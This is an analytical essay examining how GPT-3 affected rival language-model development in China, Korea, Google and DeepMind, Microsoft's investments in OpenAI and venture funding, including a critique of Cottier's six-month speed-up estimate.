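### Imitation or independent plans?

Chinese and Korean companies would probably have built larger language models without GPT-3, given the desire for models in local languages, national plans for AI and Baidu's earlier research. These reasons explain less well why four companies announced dense models of 200 to 260 billion parameters within eight months of each other. As of July 2021, Baidu's line of models had reached only 10 billion parameters.

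Baidu is a useful test of GPT-3's influence because it had known about scaling for years and had its own model design. It learned little about method from GPT-3, but by the end of 2021 it was willing to train a far larger model. Better chips and software had also become available, and Baidu had to keep up with Huawei and Inspur. Some of GPT-3's influence on Baidu may therefore have come through these competitors, which had reacted to it first.

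The evidence for a large effect is strongest for Naver. Its engineers used GPT-3's design, and its interface resembled OpenAI's. They described Huawei's PanGu-α as concurrent work, so they were probably not following it. Without GPT-3, Naver is unlikely to have produced HyperCLOVA in the same form by May 2021, though it could well have trained a smaller Korean model by then. The evidence is weakest for M6 and the sparse parts of Wu Dao, which resemble Google's models more than OpenAI's.

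### The slower year before ChatGPT

Chinese laboratories built fewer very large language models in 2022. Four of the seven models from that year in Ding and Xiao's sample generate images or video. Only GLM-130B, which Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu released in August, is a dense language model close to GPT-3's size. BAAI and its partners also trained a sparse model with 14.5 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer.

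Ding and Xiao say the race to build larger models eased after Chinchilla showed the value of more training data. A smaller model no longer indicated less interest. GLM-130B had fewer parameters than any of the four dense models of 2021, but Cottier judged it probably better than GPT-3.

But few people in China could use these models. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao counted only four that were publicly accessible, and two of those required users to apply and explain their plans. The government approved the first eight chatbots and similar models for public release in August 2023, and the list later grew to 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. These numbers partly reflect when regulators gave permission, but they suggest a much broader commercial response to ChatGPT than to GPT-3.

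Several of the early groups remained active through both periods. Baidu's Ernie Bot led the first approved batch. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua, was still developing the GLM models in 2025, when Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* reported that the company was considering a stock market listing.

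## Did investors and corporate budgets move?

On 22 July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies built a supercomputer under the deal, and OpenAI later used it to train GPT-3, so the investment helped produce GPT-3 and cannot have been a response to it. After GPT-3, in March 2021, Microsoft secretly agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, and five start-ups building language models raised about $1 billion in 2022 before ChatGPT came out. Both sums were small compared with the investment that followed ChatGPT.

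### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

Microsoft had doubted OpenAI for years. In August 2017 OpenAI asked it for an enormous amount of computing to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost made the deal "a non-starter". GeekWire found this exchange in a set of documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In January 2018 Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead, according to TechCentral.ie.

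In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates to explain why he now took OpenAI much more seriously. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to play games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. When he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's, he "got very, very worried".

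Scott's main example was BERT. Microsoft already had the design, but it took about six months to train its own copy of the larger version because its infrastructure was inadequate. That version has 340 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2. Meanwhile Google was putting BERT into its products, and Scott said similar models had raised Google Search's score on one question-answering measure by 10 percentage points. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

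Scott does not mention GPT-2 in the readable parts of the email. He may have had it in mind when he wrote about language models that were hard to replicate, since he included OpenAI among their builders. Redactions cover most of the four pages, so he may also have discussed it in the redacted text.

A memo to Microsoft's board that month supports the same conclusion. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's court testimony, he and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer whose heavy demands on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, would show what infrastructure the company needed to build. Google got this kind of demand from its own research.

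The strongest evidence that GPT-2 mattered comes from Nadella. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself and, according to Nadella, warned him that he would "burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Nadella testified that he and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. He called these models "the GPT class". By then, OpenAI had published only two models in that class, the original GPT and GPT-2.

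Nadella gave this explanation years later, after the investment had paid off and while his company was defending itself in court. His memory may also be unreliable. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), he recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the scaling laws paper when he approached Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI did not publish that paper until January 2020, six months after the deal. Altman may have shown Nadella unpublished results, or Nadella or whoever summarised the interview may have confused the order of events.

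Microsoft and OpenAI were also talking before GPT-2 appeared. Scott testified that he had dinner with Altman in 2018 and learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new company that could make a limited profit. Microsoft still had a lot to check, and GPT-2 came out while it was deciding whether to invest, so the model could have helped Altman's case.

Microsoft wanted to train large models because it feared Google, and it chose OpenAI as its partner partly because of OpenAI's language models. Without GPT-2, Microsoft would still have been behind Google, but it might have spent the money on its own researchers, as Gates preferred. OpenAI might then have struggled to pay for GPT-3.

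The investment was also less risky than its size suggests. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the money could come back to Microsoft, because OpenAI would use it to buy cloud computing from Azure. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft could therefore justify the deal even if OpenAI had a lower chance of success.

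### What Microsoft did after GPT-3

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI continued to sell access through its own interface, but only Microsoft could get the underlying model and build it into its own software. OpenAI had already promised Microsoft a commercial licence to its technology in the 2019 agreement, so the new licence partly resulted from that deal.

GPT-3 seems to have changed Nadella's mind about the technology more than GPT-2 did. WIRED asked him in 2023 when he had realised how important the technology would be, and he pointed to the move from "GPT 2.5 to 3" (exchange reproduced in OnMSFT, 2023). He said the model had become very good at writing code although nobody had trained it only for that, and "That's when I became a believer." OpenAI never published a GPT-2.5, so he may have meant an internal model. His answer implies that he approved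 the first $1 billion before he was fully convinced.

| Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI | Amount | Most recent major model or product |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion | GPT-2, 5 months earlier |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | GPT-3, 10 months earlier |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | ChatGPT, 2 months earlier |

Microsoft's second commitment is the most likely direct effect of GPT-3 on its budget. But Microsoft had held an option to invest a second billion since 2019, so it had already considered investing about half as much. OpenAI also needed money to keep training larger models. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted to make it "a bunch of money" as quickly as possible, and that OpenAI was willing to move significantly from the proposed terms. Microsoft did not disclose the deal until January 2023, so the deal could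 not have encouraged other investors before then.

Microsoft began planning its $10 billion investment of 2023 well before ChatGPT came out. In April 2022, as the company prepared to invest the money, Nadella wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. He was referring to the 1980s, when IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers and Microsoft became the more important company. Negotiations began in the summer of 2022, according to GeekWire's review of the filings.

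By then, Microsoft was looking for revenue as well as technical progress. A model's ability to complete tasks from a few examples could interest a company, but a $10 billion investment required evidence that customers would pay. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company needed $100 million in revenue in 2022 to justify the next investment, according to testimony from Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president. Microsoft had also seen people use a descendant of GPT-3 in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant it first offered in June 2021.

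Nadella called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI a "one-way door". He testified that the company could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams would have less computing power.

The possible reward was large. A memo to the board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed in total. Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero. In a simple bet between those two outcomes, Microsoft would break even if the chance of success were

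13 / 92 ≈ 14 percent

This calculation does not account for the years Microsoft would have to wait for its money. It also treats the $13 billion as a single decision, although Microsoft could have stopped after the first or second round. Even so, it shows why the company did not need to be sure that language models would succeed.

### Venture capital and the start-ups

Few outside investors had joined Microsoft in 2019. According to a memo from that June, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of the money invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm. This implies that the other investors had contributed only about $180 million, even though GPT-2 had been public for four months.

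Investors took an interest in GPT-3 once the public did. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released a special podcast episode, *16 Minutes on the News #37*, on 29 July 2020, nine days after the surge of tweets about GPT-3. In it, Chen and Chokshi (2020) discussed the excitement around what they presented as a commercial product. But a podcast costs an investment firm very little, and the first large funding rounds for companies building similar models came almost a year later.

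The table gives the publicly reported rounds of five such companies.

| Company | Founded | Rounds before ChatGPT | Funding in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 2017 | $64 million in July 2022, after smaller earlier rounds | $208 million |
| Cohere | 2019 | $40 million in September 2021, $125 million in February 2022 | $270 million |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $124 million in May 2021, $580 million in April 2022 | Several rounds, including up to $4 billion from Amazon |
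| Adept | 2022 | $65 million in April 2022 | $350 million |
| Inflection | 2022 | $225 million in May 2022 | $1.3 billion |

AI21 Labs and Cohere were founded before GPT-3 appeared, so it can't be the reason they were started. One of Cohere's founders, Aidan Gomez, had helped invent the Transformer at Google. GPT-3 probably made it easier for both companies to raise money, because their founders could point to it as a finished product when investors asked what a large language model was for.

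Anthropic had a stronger connection to GPT-3 because several of its founders had built it. Investors were paying partly for skills that few others had. The company would hardly have existed in the same form without GPT-3, but its early funding does not show how strongly GPT-3 influenced investors who had no access to the people who made it.

The founders of Adept and Inflection also had earlier reasons to believe in large models. David Luan of Adept had led engineering at OpenAI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company in 2018, before GPT-2 came out, according to Scott's testimony.

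A single investor can distort the totals. Anthropic and Cohere together raised $164 million in 2021 and $705 million in 2022, but about $500 million of the 2022 total came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and an affiliated firm, as part of Anthropic's $580 million round that April. Without that money, the 2022 total falls to about $205 million, only about 25 percent more than the year before. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a prominent funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, so he may have wanted to support Anthropic's safety research as well as make a profit.

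### Allowing for the boom in all AI funding

Venture investors put far more money into technology companies of all kinds in 2021, when interest rates were very low, so a rise in funding for language models after GPT-3 could have been part of a general boom. One way to allow for this is to subtract the growth in all AI investment from the growth in investment in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code).

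According to the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 amount and about 30 times the 2019 amount. These multiples imply about $2.8 billion in 2022 and $0.84 billion in 2019, the last full year before GPT-3.

For private investment in AI as a whole, successive editions of the index report growth of 9.3 percent in 2020, slightly more than a doubling in 2021 and a fall of 26.7 percent in 2022. Together these changes give

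1.093 × 2 × 0.733 ≈ 1.6

so total investment rose by about 60 percent between 2019 and 2022. Stanford revises its figures for past years, which makes this only an approximation.

| | 2019 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI | $0.84 billion to $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion to $25.2 billion |
| Growth in generative AI | 230% | 800% |
| Growth in all private AI investment | 60% | −7% |
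| Difference, in percentage points | 170 | 807 |

If investment in generative AI had grown only as fast as in the rest of the field, it would have been about $1.3 billion in 2022. The actual total was about $1.5 billion higher. In 2023 the gap was about $22.6 billion, some 15 times as large.

The $1.5 billion is not an estimate of GPT-3's effect. Generative AI might have grown faster than the rest of the field without it, because chips and software were improving and investors often move towards newer areas. The period also includes the summer of 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became popular. GPT-3 used different methods and produced text, so it is hard to credit it with all the money that image generators attracted.

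The subtraction could also underestimate the effect. If GPT-3 made investors more optimistic about every kind of AI company, the 60 percent growth that the calculation removes includes part of GPT-3's influence. A proper comparison group would be companies that GPT-3 did not affect but that otherwise had the same prospects as generative AI companies. The index contains no such group because the founders and investors in the industry it covers all heard about GPT-3.

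A few deals also dominate the figures. FTX's investment in Anthropic equals about a third of the $1.5 billion excess. Microsoft's second commitment to OpenAI, up to $2 billion in 2021, was bigger than the whole excess but secret until 2023. Anyone judging the response to GPT-3 in 2022 from published totals would therefore have missed the largest known investor.

### The billion-dollar model that did not come

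Some observers expected GPT-3 to prompt much more investment, and quickly. In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, wrote in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". An overhang here means that people could already build a far more powerful system but have not realised it.

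Jones compared GPT-3's cost with what large companies could afford. He put the computing at $5 million and guessed that salaries added another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. He rounded their combined spending to roughly $100 billion a year, so a $1 billion language model would take about 1 percent of it. Even if chips got no cheaper, 100 times as much computing as GPT-3 used would cost $500 million.

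He then considered what might prevent such a project. A model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which he thought companies could find. Chip supply was a more serious problem. GPT-3 had used about 1 percent of what NVIDIA sold to data centres in a quarter, so several companies scaling up by a factor of 100 could exhaust it. He also noted that the scaling laws might fail at less than three times GPT-3's training compute.

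Jones thought the main obstacle was that executives still regarded language research as a curiosity. Some readers were less confident that executives would change their minds. One doubted that many people at Google could approve even a $15 million project, and was unsure the market for GPT-3 would justify one. Another pointed out that car makers had expected electric cars for years but had been slow to switch.

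The sceptical readers were closer to the truth about the next two years. PaLM used eight times GPT-3's training compute, but at the prices Jones used it would have cost Google about $40 million, far less than $1 billion. Nine months after his post, Jones wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". Persuading the people who controlled budgets had been much harder than he had expected. He also realised that his own reaction to GPT-3 had been unusually strong. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew nobody else who had.

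Jones did not know that Microsoft had agreed about a month earlier to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI. Given that deal, his estimate of what a large company would pay was reasonable, but he had expected the money to go to projects inside Google and Facebook. Microsoft's investment also covered several years of OpenAI's general work, including serving customers, and did not commit $1 billion to a single model.

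OpenAI eventually came close to the size Jones had predicted. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between 60 and 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million. Reaching nearly the scale Jones imagined therefore took about two years, and OpenAI was already convinced of scaling before GPT-3 existed.

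### Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT

The start-ups that raised money after GPT-3 raised much more after ChatGPT. AI21 Labs, Cohere, Adept and Inflection together raised about $480 million in 2022 and $2.1 billion in 2023. Successful young companies normally raise larger sums as they grow, so ChatGPT was not responsible for all of the increase. But it very likely contributed, because the four companies' combined funding more than quadrupled in a year when private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly.

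After rising in 2023, private investment in generative AI grew another 18.7 percent in 2024, to $33.9 billion, according to the AI Index's 2025 edition. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, it was only about $2.8 billion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in May 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running the models, would exceed $100 billion by the end of June.

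How much investment can be attributed to GPT-3 depends heavily on Microsoft's $10 billion deal of January 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks GPT-3 affected investment more than ChatGPT did. That seems implausible judging only by when deals closed, but Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion deal by April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If the 2023 total includes the full $10 billion, attributing that sum to GPT-3 raises the excess after GPT-3 from $1.5 billion to $11.5 billion and cuts the excess after ChatGPT to $12.6 billion, which makes the two about the same size.

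That way of counting is the most favorable to GPT-3. Microsoft had not signed the deal when ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI's revenue target suggests that Microsoft could still have reduced the amount or walked away. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, which made the investment much easier to defend. Backing OpenAI in 2019 had also put Microsoft in a position to make the offer, and that decision had more to do with Google than with GPT-2.

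## By how many months did GPT-3 speed up rival language models?

In December 2022 Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3 had sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months. He was very uncertain, and his 90 percent interval ran from 1 to 18 months. He published his reasoning with the estimate.

The speed-up cannot be calculated from the timeline of rival models alone, because nobody can observe when those models would have been finished without GPT-3. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 sped Gopher up by a year if DeepMind would otherwise have finished in December 2021, but not at all if it would have finished in December 2020 anyway. Cottier therefore began with something easier to measure, which was how much earlier GPT-3 came than experts would have expected just before it appeared. He estimated 11 months,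 then lowered that figure by judgement to get the effect on Google and DeepMind.

Without learning from GPT-3, a rival might have reached the same scale only when the rest of the field did. In that case, GPT-3 could have brought the rival's work forward by as much as GPT-3 itself was early. The speed-up would be smaller if the rival was already planning a similar model.

### How early was GPT-3?

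Cottier took Epoch AI's chart of training compute, removed GPT-3 and everything after it, and extended the trend with a straight edge to see when it would reach 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-3's training compute. The result depended heavily on which models he included, so he tried five versions. On Epoch's chart, the deep learning era begins around 2010 and the large-scale era around 2015.

| Models in the trend | Growth in compute per year | Date the trend reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
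|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, deep learning era | 6-fold | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, large-scale era | 13-fold | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, large-scale era | 2.5-fold | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |
| All AI models, deep learning era | Not stated | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | 2-fold | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |

He gave the most weight to the trend for language models over the whole era, because it covered the right kind of model and had the most data. The weighted average is

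0.4 × 17 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.2 × 33 + 0.1 × 22 ≈ 25 months

which means that GPT-3's compute would have been normal in June 2022. (October 2026 is actually 77 months after May 2020, but correcting the slip adds only 0.2 months to the average.)

Cottier did not trust this figure much. A trend line through all notable models shows when an average one would use a given amount of compute, and experts would have expected the most expensive model to get there sooner. Several leading language models had used about ten times as much compute as the trend for their date, so he also estimated when the main language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That was late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3.

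Cottier's last piece of evidence came from an unnamed researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have". The researcher said that other groups were training larger models every few months, but that not everyone could see that scale was the main reason the models were improving. Cottier counted this as an estimate of 12 months.

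He gave the average trends a weight of 30 percent, the upper range of the trend 50 percent and the researcher's remark 20 percent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier thought GPT-3 came early because OpenAI was willing and able to pay for more compute. He thought willingness mattered more than ability, particularly in comparison with Google.

### How much the answer depends on the method

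The 11-month average combines widely differing figures, and it changes a lot when one of them is left out. Cottier's final estimate of six months is 55 percent of that average. He did not use a fixed percentage, but taking 55 percent of the other averages gives a rough idea of how far his final estimate might have moved.

| Calculation | Months by which GPT-3 was early | Speed-up for rivals after the same cut |
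|---|---|---|
| As Cottier published it | 11 | 6 |
| Without the 75-month trend | 9 | 5 |
| Without any of the average trends | 5 | 3 |
| Without the upper range of the trend | 20 | 11 |
| Without the researcher's remark | 11 | 6 |
| All three methods weighted equally | 13 | 7 |

The 75-month figure deserves little weight. It comes from noisy data that cover a short period and mix language models with programs that play games or recognise images. Cottier left it out when he calculated his margin of error but kept it in the average.

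The choice between the average trends and the upper range is more important, and the upper range is the better baseline because anyone asking in early 2020 when the first model of GPT-3's size would appear was asking about the most ambitious laboratory. The 17-month gap on the main language trend implies that GPT-3 used about 14 times as much compute as the trend predicted for its date. Google's Meena, in January 2020, had used about 11 times as much as the trend predicted. A Google translation system from 2014 had used about 18 times as much, and the one Google published in 2016 had used roughly 350 times as much. Cottier excluded the 2016 system as too extreme to guide expectations. Even without it, GPT-3 was about as far above the trend as Google's leading language models had been before it.

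The tenfold allowance is a rough reading of a chart. On a trend that grows sixfold a year, a tenfold difference is worth 15 months, so the allowance moves GPT-3 from 17 months early to 2. A fivefold allowance would make it six or seven months early, and an 18-fold allowance, equal to the 2014 translation system's excess, would make it about two months late.

GPT-3 looks later still when compared with the rest of AI. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used for the largest AI training runs had doubled about ten times in the previous three years. An online analysis in early 2021 estimated that it had grown by less than a factor of two over the next three years. Staying on the earlier trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. So although GPT-3 was unusually expensive for a language model, the largest training run in AI was well behind the pace of a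 few years earlier.

Cottier's interval of 5 to 17 months for how early GPT-3 came is too narrow. He gave each of the three methods a margin of 10 months either way, and combining them as if their errors were independent gives

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months

on either side of 11. But the average trends and the upper range come from the same chart, and both depend strongly on the same line. If Epoch's data put that line too low, both would be wrong in the same direction. Cottier acknowledged this and said that the interval should probably be wider. Treating the errors of those two methods as fully shared widens it to between 3 and 19 months.

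The 10-month margin is too small. It is the standard deviation of the four trend results that remain after dropping the 75-month figure. In a normal distribution, about 68 percent of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average, while a 90 percent interval needs 1.645 standard deviations on either side, or about 16 months. Cottier gives this rule himself in separate advice on making estimates. With both corrections, the interval runs from about 3 months late to 25 months early, so GPT-3 may not have been early at all.

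Two of the three central estimates, 2 months and 25 months, also fall outside the interval of 5 to 17. Averaging methods that disagree this much should not produce such a narrow interval. Cottier also writes that 5 to 17 months after May 2020 is October 2020 to October 2022, but 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021. The 2022 date is probably a typing error, since his calculation supports the 17 months.

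### From 11 months to six

Cottier treated the 11 months as a strong starting point, then lowered it based on what he knew about Google and DeepMind. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had not found GPT-3 surprising in its size or performance. He also thought the compute trends did not fully reflect how interested leading laboratories had become in language models since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published BERT. Laboratories with that much interest would have caught up sooner than the old trend implies.

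He gave a wider interval, 1 to 18 months, because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning in the spring of 2020. His estimate of six months was a judgment, and someone else with the same evidence could reasonably have chosen three or nine.

Cottier made odd use of the researcher's remark. It was his only direct evidence of how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories, and the researcher's estimate was a year. Cottier instead used it to help estimate when people had expected GPT-3, and he gave it only a fifth of the weight, so it barely changed the result. He had reason to be careful with an offhand comment, and the researcher admitted that it was hard to know. But Turc's comment was also one person's opinion and didn't include a number of months, and Cottier cut his estimate nearly in half partly because of it.

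Cottier also does not specify which event came six months earlier. He refers to Google's and DeepMind's "work scaling up language models", which could mean starting a project, getting a budget or finishing a model. If he meant finishing a model, the estimate implies the following dates.

| Model | Finished training | Without GPT-3, six months later | Without GPT-3, 1 to 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
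| Gopher | December 2020 | June 2021 | January 2021 to June 2022 |
| PaLM | About November 2021 | About May 2022 | December 2021 to May 2023 |

Using one number for both companies is a simplification. DeepMind already had a group working on larger language models, and it finished Gopher about 11 months before Google finished PaLM. GPT-3 may have barely affected when DeepMind's group got its chips but greatly affected what Google Brain decided to build, or the reverse. The lower end of the interval may also be too high. It leaves only about a 5 percent chance that the speed-up was less than a month, although DeepMind had started before GPT-3 appeared and nobody outside the company knows its plans.

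A partial check is whether Google's and DeepMind's models moved further ahead of the earlier compute trend after GPT-3. Google published Meena about 14 months before Cottier's main trend for language models reached Meena's training compute, and PaLM about 8 months before the trend reached PaLM's, so Google's lead over the trend shrank. DeepMind published Gopher about 2 months before the trend reached Gopher's training compute, but it had held the model back for most of a year. Had it published promptly, Gopher would have been about 11 months ahead of the trend.

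These comparisons provide no evidence that GPT-3 made Google spend more on training than it would have otherwise, though it may have changed what Google built. Google may also have fallen below its earlier pace for unrelated reasons, and GPT-3 might have kept it from falling further.

### Would somebody else have found it independently?

The speed-up would be close to zero if another laboratory had been about to make the same discovery. Cottier thought independent discovery played no significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. The strongest reason to doubt him is that the scaling laws had been public since 23 January 2020. A laboratory that had already trained a model the size of GPT-2 could have read them and immediately started training a much larger one.

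Cottier estimated how quickly a laboratory could have published a model like GPT-3 if it had started on the day OpenAI's scaling laws paper came out. He allowed two months to prepare, one to train the model and one to test it and publish, which would have taken the laboratory to late May, when the GPT-3 paper appeared. He acknowledged that a month was probably too short for the last step, because Meta took about four months to publish OPT-175B after training it. At Meta's pace, including 78 days to build the model, the laboratory would have published in about August 2020, but none did. Such a project would have been independent of GPT-3 but still inspired by OpenAI.

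DeepMind's early work on language models, and the fear inside OpenAI that someone else might publish first, also suggest that other labs had the same idea. But no one else published a GPT-3-like model until Naver did, a year after the GPT-3 paper. Many others then followed. Since a capable team could build one in about three months, Cottier concluded that most of these projects had probably started after GPT-3.

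A rival might instead have had a similar result ready in the spring of 2020 but held it back to do more research and announce something more original, because publishing just after OpenAI would have won little credit. Cottier thought this research would probably have taken less than six months. Nothing relevant appeared in that time, so he judged this scenario less than 50 percent likely.

That silence is weak evidence, since DeepMind later kept Gopher private for a year. The training dates that laboratories eventually published are better evidence. Among the models with published dates, no rival trained before Gopher was as good as GPT-3.

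It is harder to judge whether someone would have found it by 2021 or 2022. Gwern argued in August 2020 that companies can ignore an affordable idea for a very long time, citing AlexNet, the program that showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images. AlexNet ran on hardware that cost about $1,000. Many companies could have paid for the same computing years earlier, at much higher prices, but none was convinced enough to try. If scaling up language models also needed someone with unusually stubborn conviction, it could have taken years longer without OpenAI.

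A reader of Gwern's argument replied that it is hard to have conviction without results. By 2020 neural networks had succeeded at so many things that managers were much easier to persuade than they had been before AlexNet. The reader added that NVIDIA had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and that Microsoft seemed to have trained Turing-NLG mainly to test its DeepSpeed software. Companies were building larger models because they worked better in products, and they did not need a theory of intelligence to continue. This is a good reason to expect steady growth, but a less convincing reason to expect a sudden tenfold jump like the one OpenAI had made.

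Godwin's *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* gives more support to the idea that rivals would have taken a long time to build a similar model on their own. He writes that it was not at all clear in 2019 that training on the whole internet would lead to such impressive abilities. He calls GPT-3 "the significant innovation" and thinks the field has followed the same playbook ever since. If so, GPT-3 was more than an early version of what everyone was already trying to build. He attributes OpenAI's later advantage mostly to how quickly it released products. He does not estimate how long anyone else would have taken to build such a model.

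Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, it would have been six months before anyone else discovered either a model with roughly GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. He took this figure from his estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, and gave the same interval of 1 to 18 months.

These two durations should not be equal. For the first rival to match GPT-3, they are related by

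speed-up = months needed without GPT-3 − months actually taken

DeepMind finished its model in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by six months, DeepMind would have taken 13 months without it and finished in June 2021. But if another rival would have finished within six months without GPT-3, it would have done so by November 2020, at least a month before DeepMind, and the speed-up would then be about zero.

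The wide intervals reduce the conflict, because 13 months is within the range of 1 to 18. Cottier also included rediscovery of the scaling laws, which is cheaper than training a giant model and could have happened sooner. But the two central estimates for the model itself are incompatible. Six months is easier to defend as the speed-up than as the wait, because Cottier adjusted it for what he knew about Google and DeepMind.

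Cottier thought OpenAI might have published GPT-3 and the scaling laws earlier than necessary to be first, but he lacked the evidence to be confident. If the next laboratory was 13 months behind, OpenAI could have kept both papers private until well into 2021 without losing the credit, although its staff could not have known that at the time.

### What the six months include

Cottier said he could not tell whether the speed-up came from private knowledge of GPT-3, the paper, the publicity that followed or a combination of these. His evidence does not separate these causes, because the compute trends show only that GPT-3 was early and Irving's remark about the push at DeepMind does not identify which of them was responsible.

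The number therefore combines the demonstration effect with whatever Google and DeepMind learned about method. The paper's technical details probably saved companies with experienced engineers some weeks of testing, so most of any six-month gain would have to come from the demonstration. This is an inference from what those companies could already do, and Cottier did not estimate the two parts separately.

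The paper would have sped up rivals' engineering more if OpenAI had released the software it used to split GPT-3 across many chips. Cottier thinks researchers led by NVIDIA later had to spend time developing similar software. Google and DeepMind trained their models on Google's own chips, with different software, so they might not have gained much from OpenAI's code.

Rivals could also have heard about GPT-3 before the paper came out. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that the model finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper. At least two people at leading laboratories told him informally that information about unpublished models sometimes leaks. A magazine article, for example, seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work towards it, 11 months before the company announced it. He had no record of a GPT-3 leak.

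Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most accelerated the models he studied, ahead of donated computing and free training software. Yet he is very uncertain whether the hype strongly influenced decisions at specific leading laboratories. Both could be true if publicity mattered most to start-ups and volunteers, who were less likely to have read the paper closely or heard about the model privately. If so, the six-month speed-up for Google and DeepMind would depend less on the July 2020 publicity than his ranking suggests.

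The lack of a breakdown by cause matters because different choices by OpenAI would have removed different causes. If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, there would have been nothing to leak, publish or demonstrate. If it had built the model in secret, rumours could still have spread and departing staff would still have taken their experience to other companies. If it had published the paper but not opened its paid interface, rivals would have had all the technical information without the public excitement. The six-month estimate applies to the first case. If it is right, keeping quiet could have delayed Google and DeepMind by at most six months, and nobody has estimated how much shorter the delay would have been in the other two cases.

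The estimate also covers only Google. Naver followed GPT-3's design closely and had no comparable model of its own, so its speed-up could have been much larger than Google's. Chinese laboratories differed from one another as much as they did from Google. An average for the whole industry would need an estimate for each laboratory, including those that considered building a large model and decided against it.

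### Other estimates

People who measured performance instead of compute thought GPT-3 was further ahead. One participant in an online debate in November 2021 had charted language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between at each step. GPT-3 improved on the previous best by about as much as the field normally managed in one or two years. The participant considered this a jump, though not a very shocking one.

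Gwern objected that a year or two on this chart meant very little, because perplexity, like the loss, does not show which abilities a model will gain. Other participants replied that perplexity often tracks what people notice. In Google's tests of Meena, people rated the answers from versions with lower perplexity as more sensible and specific, and the relationship was almost linear.

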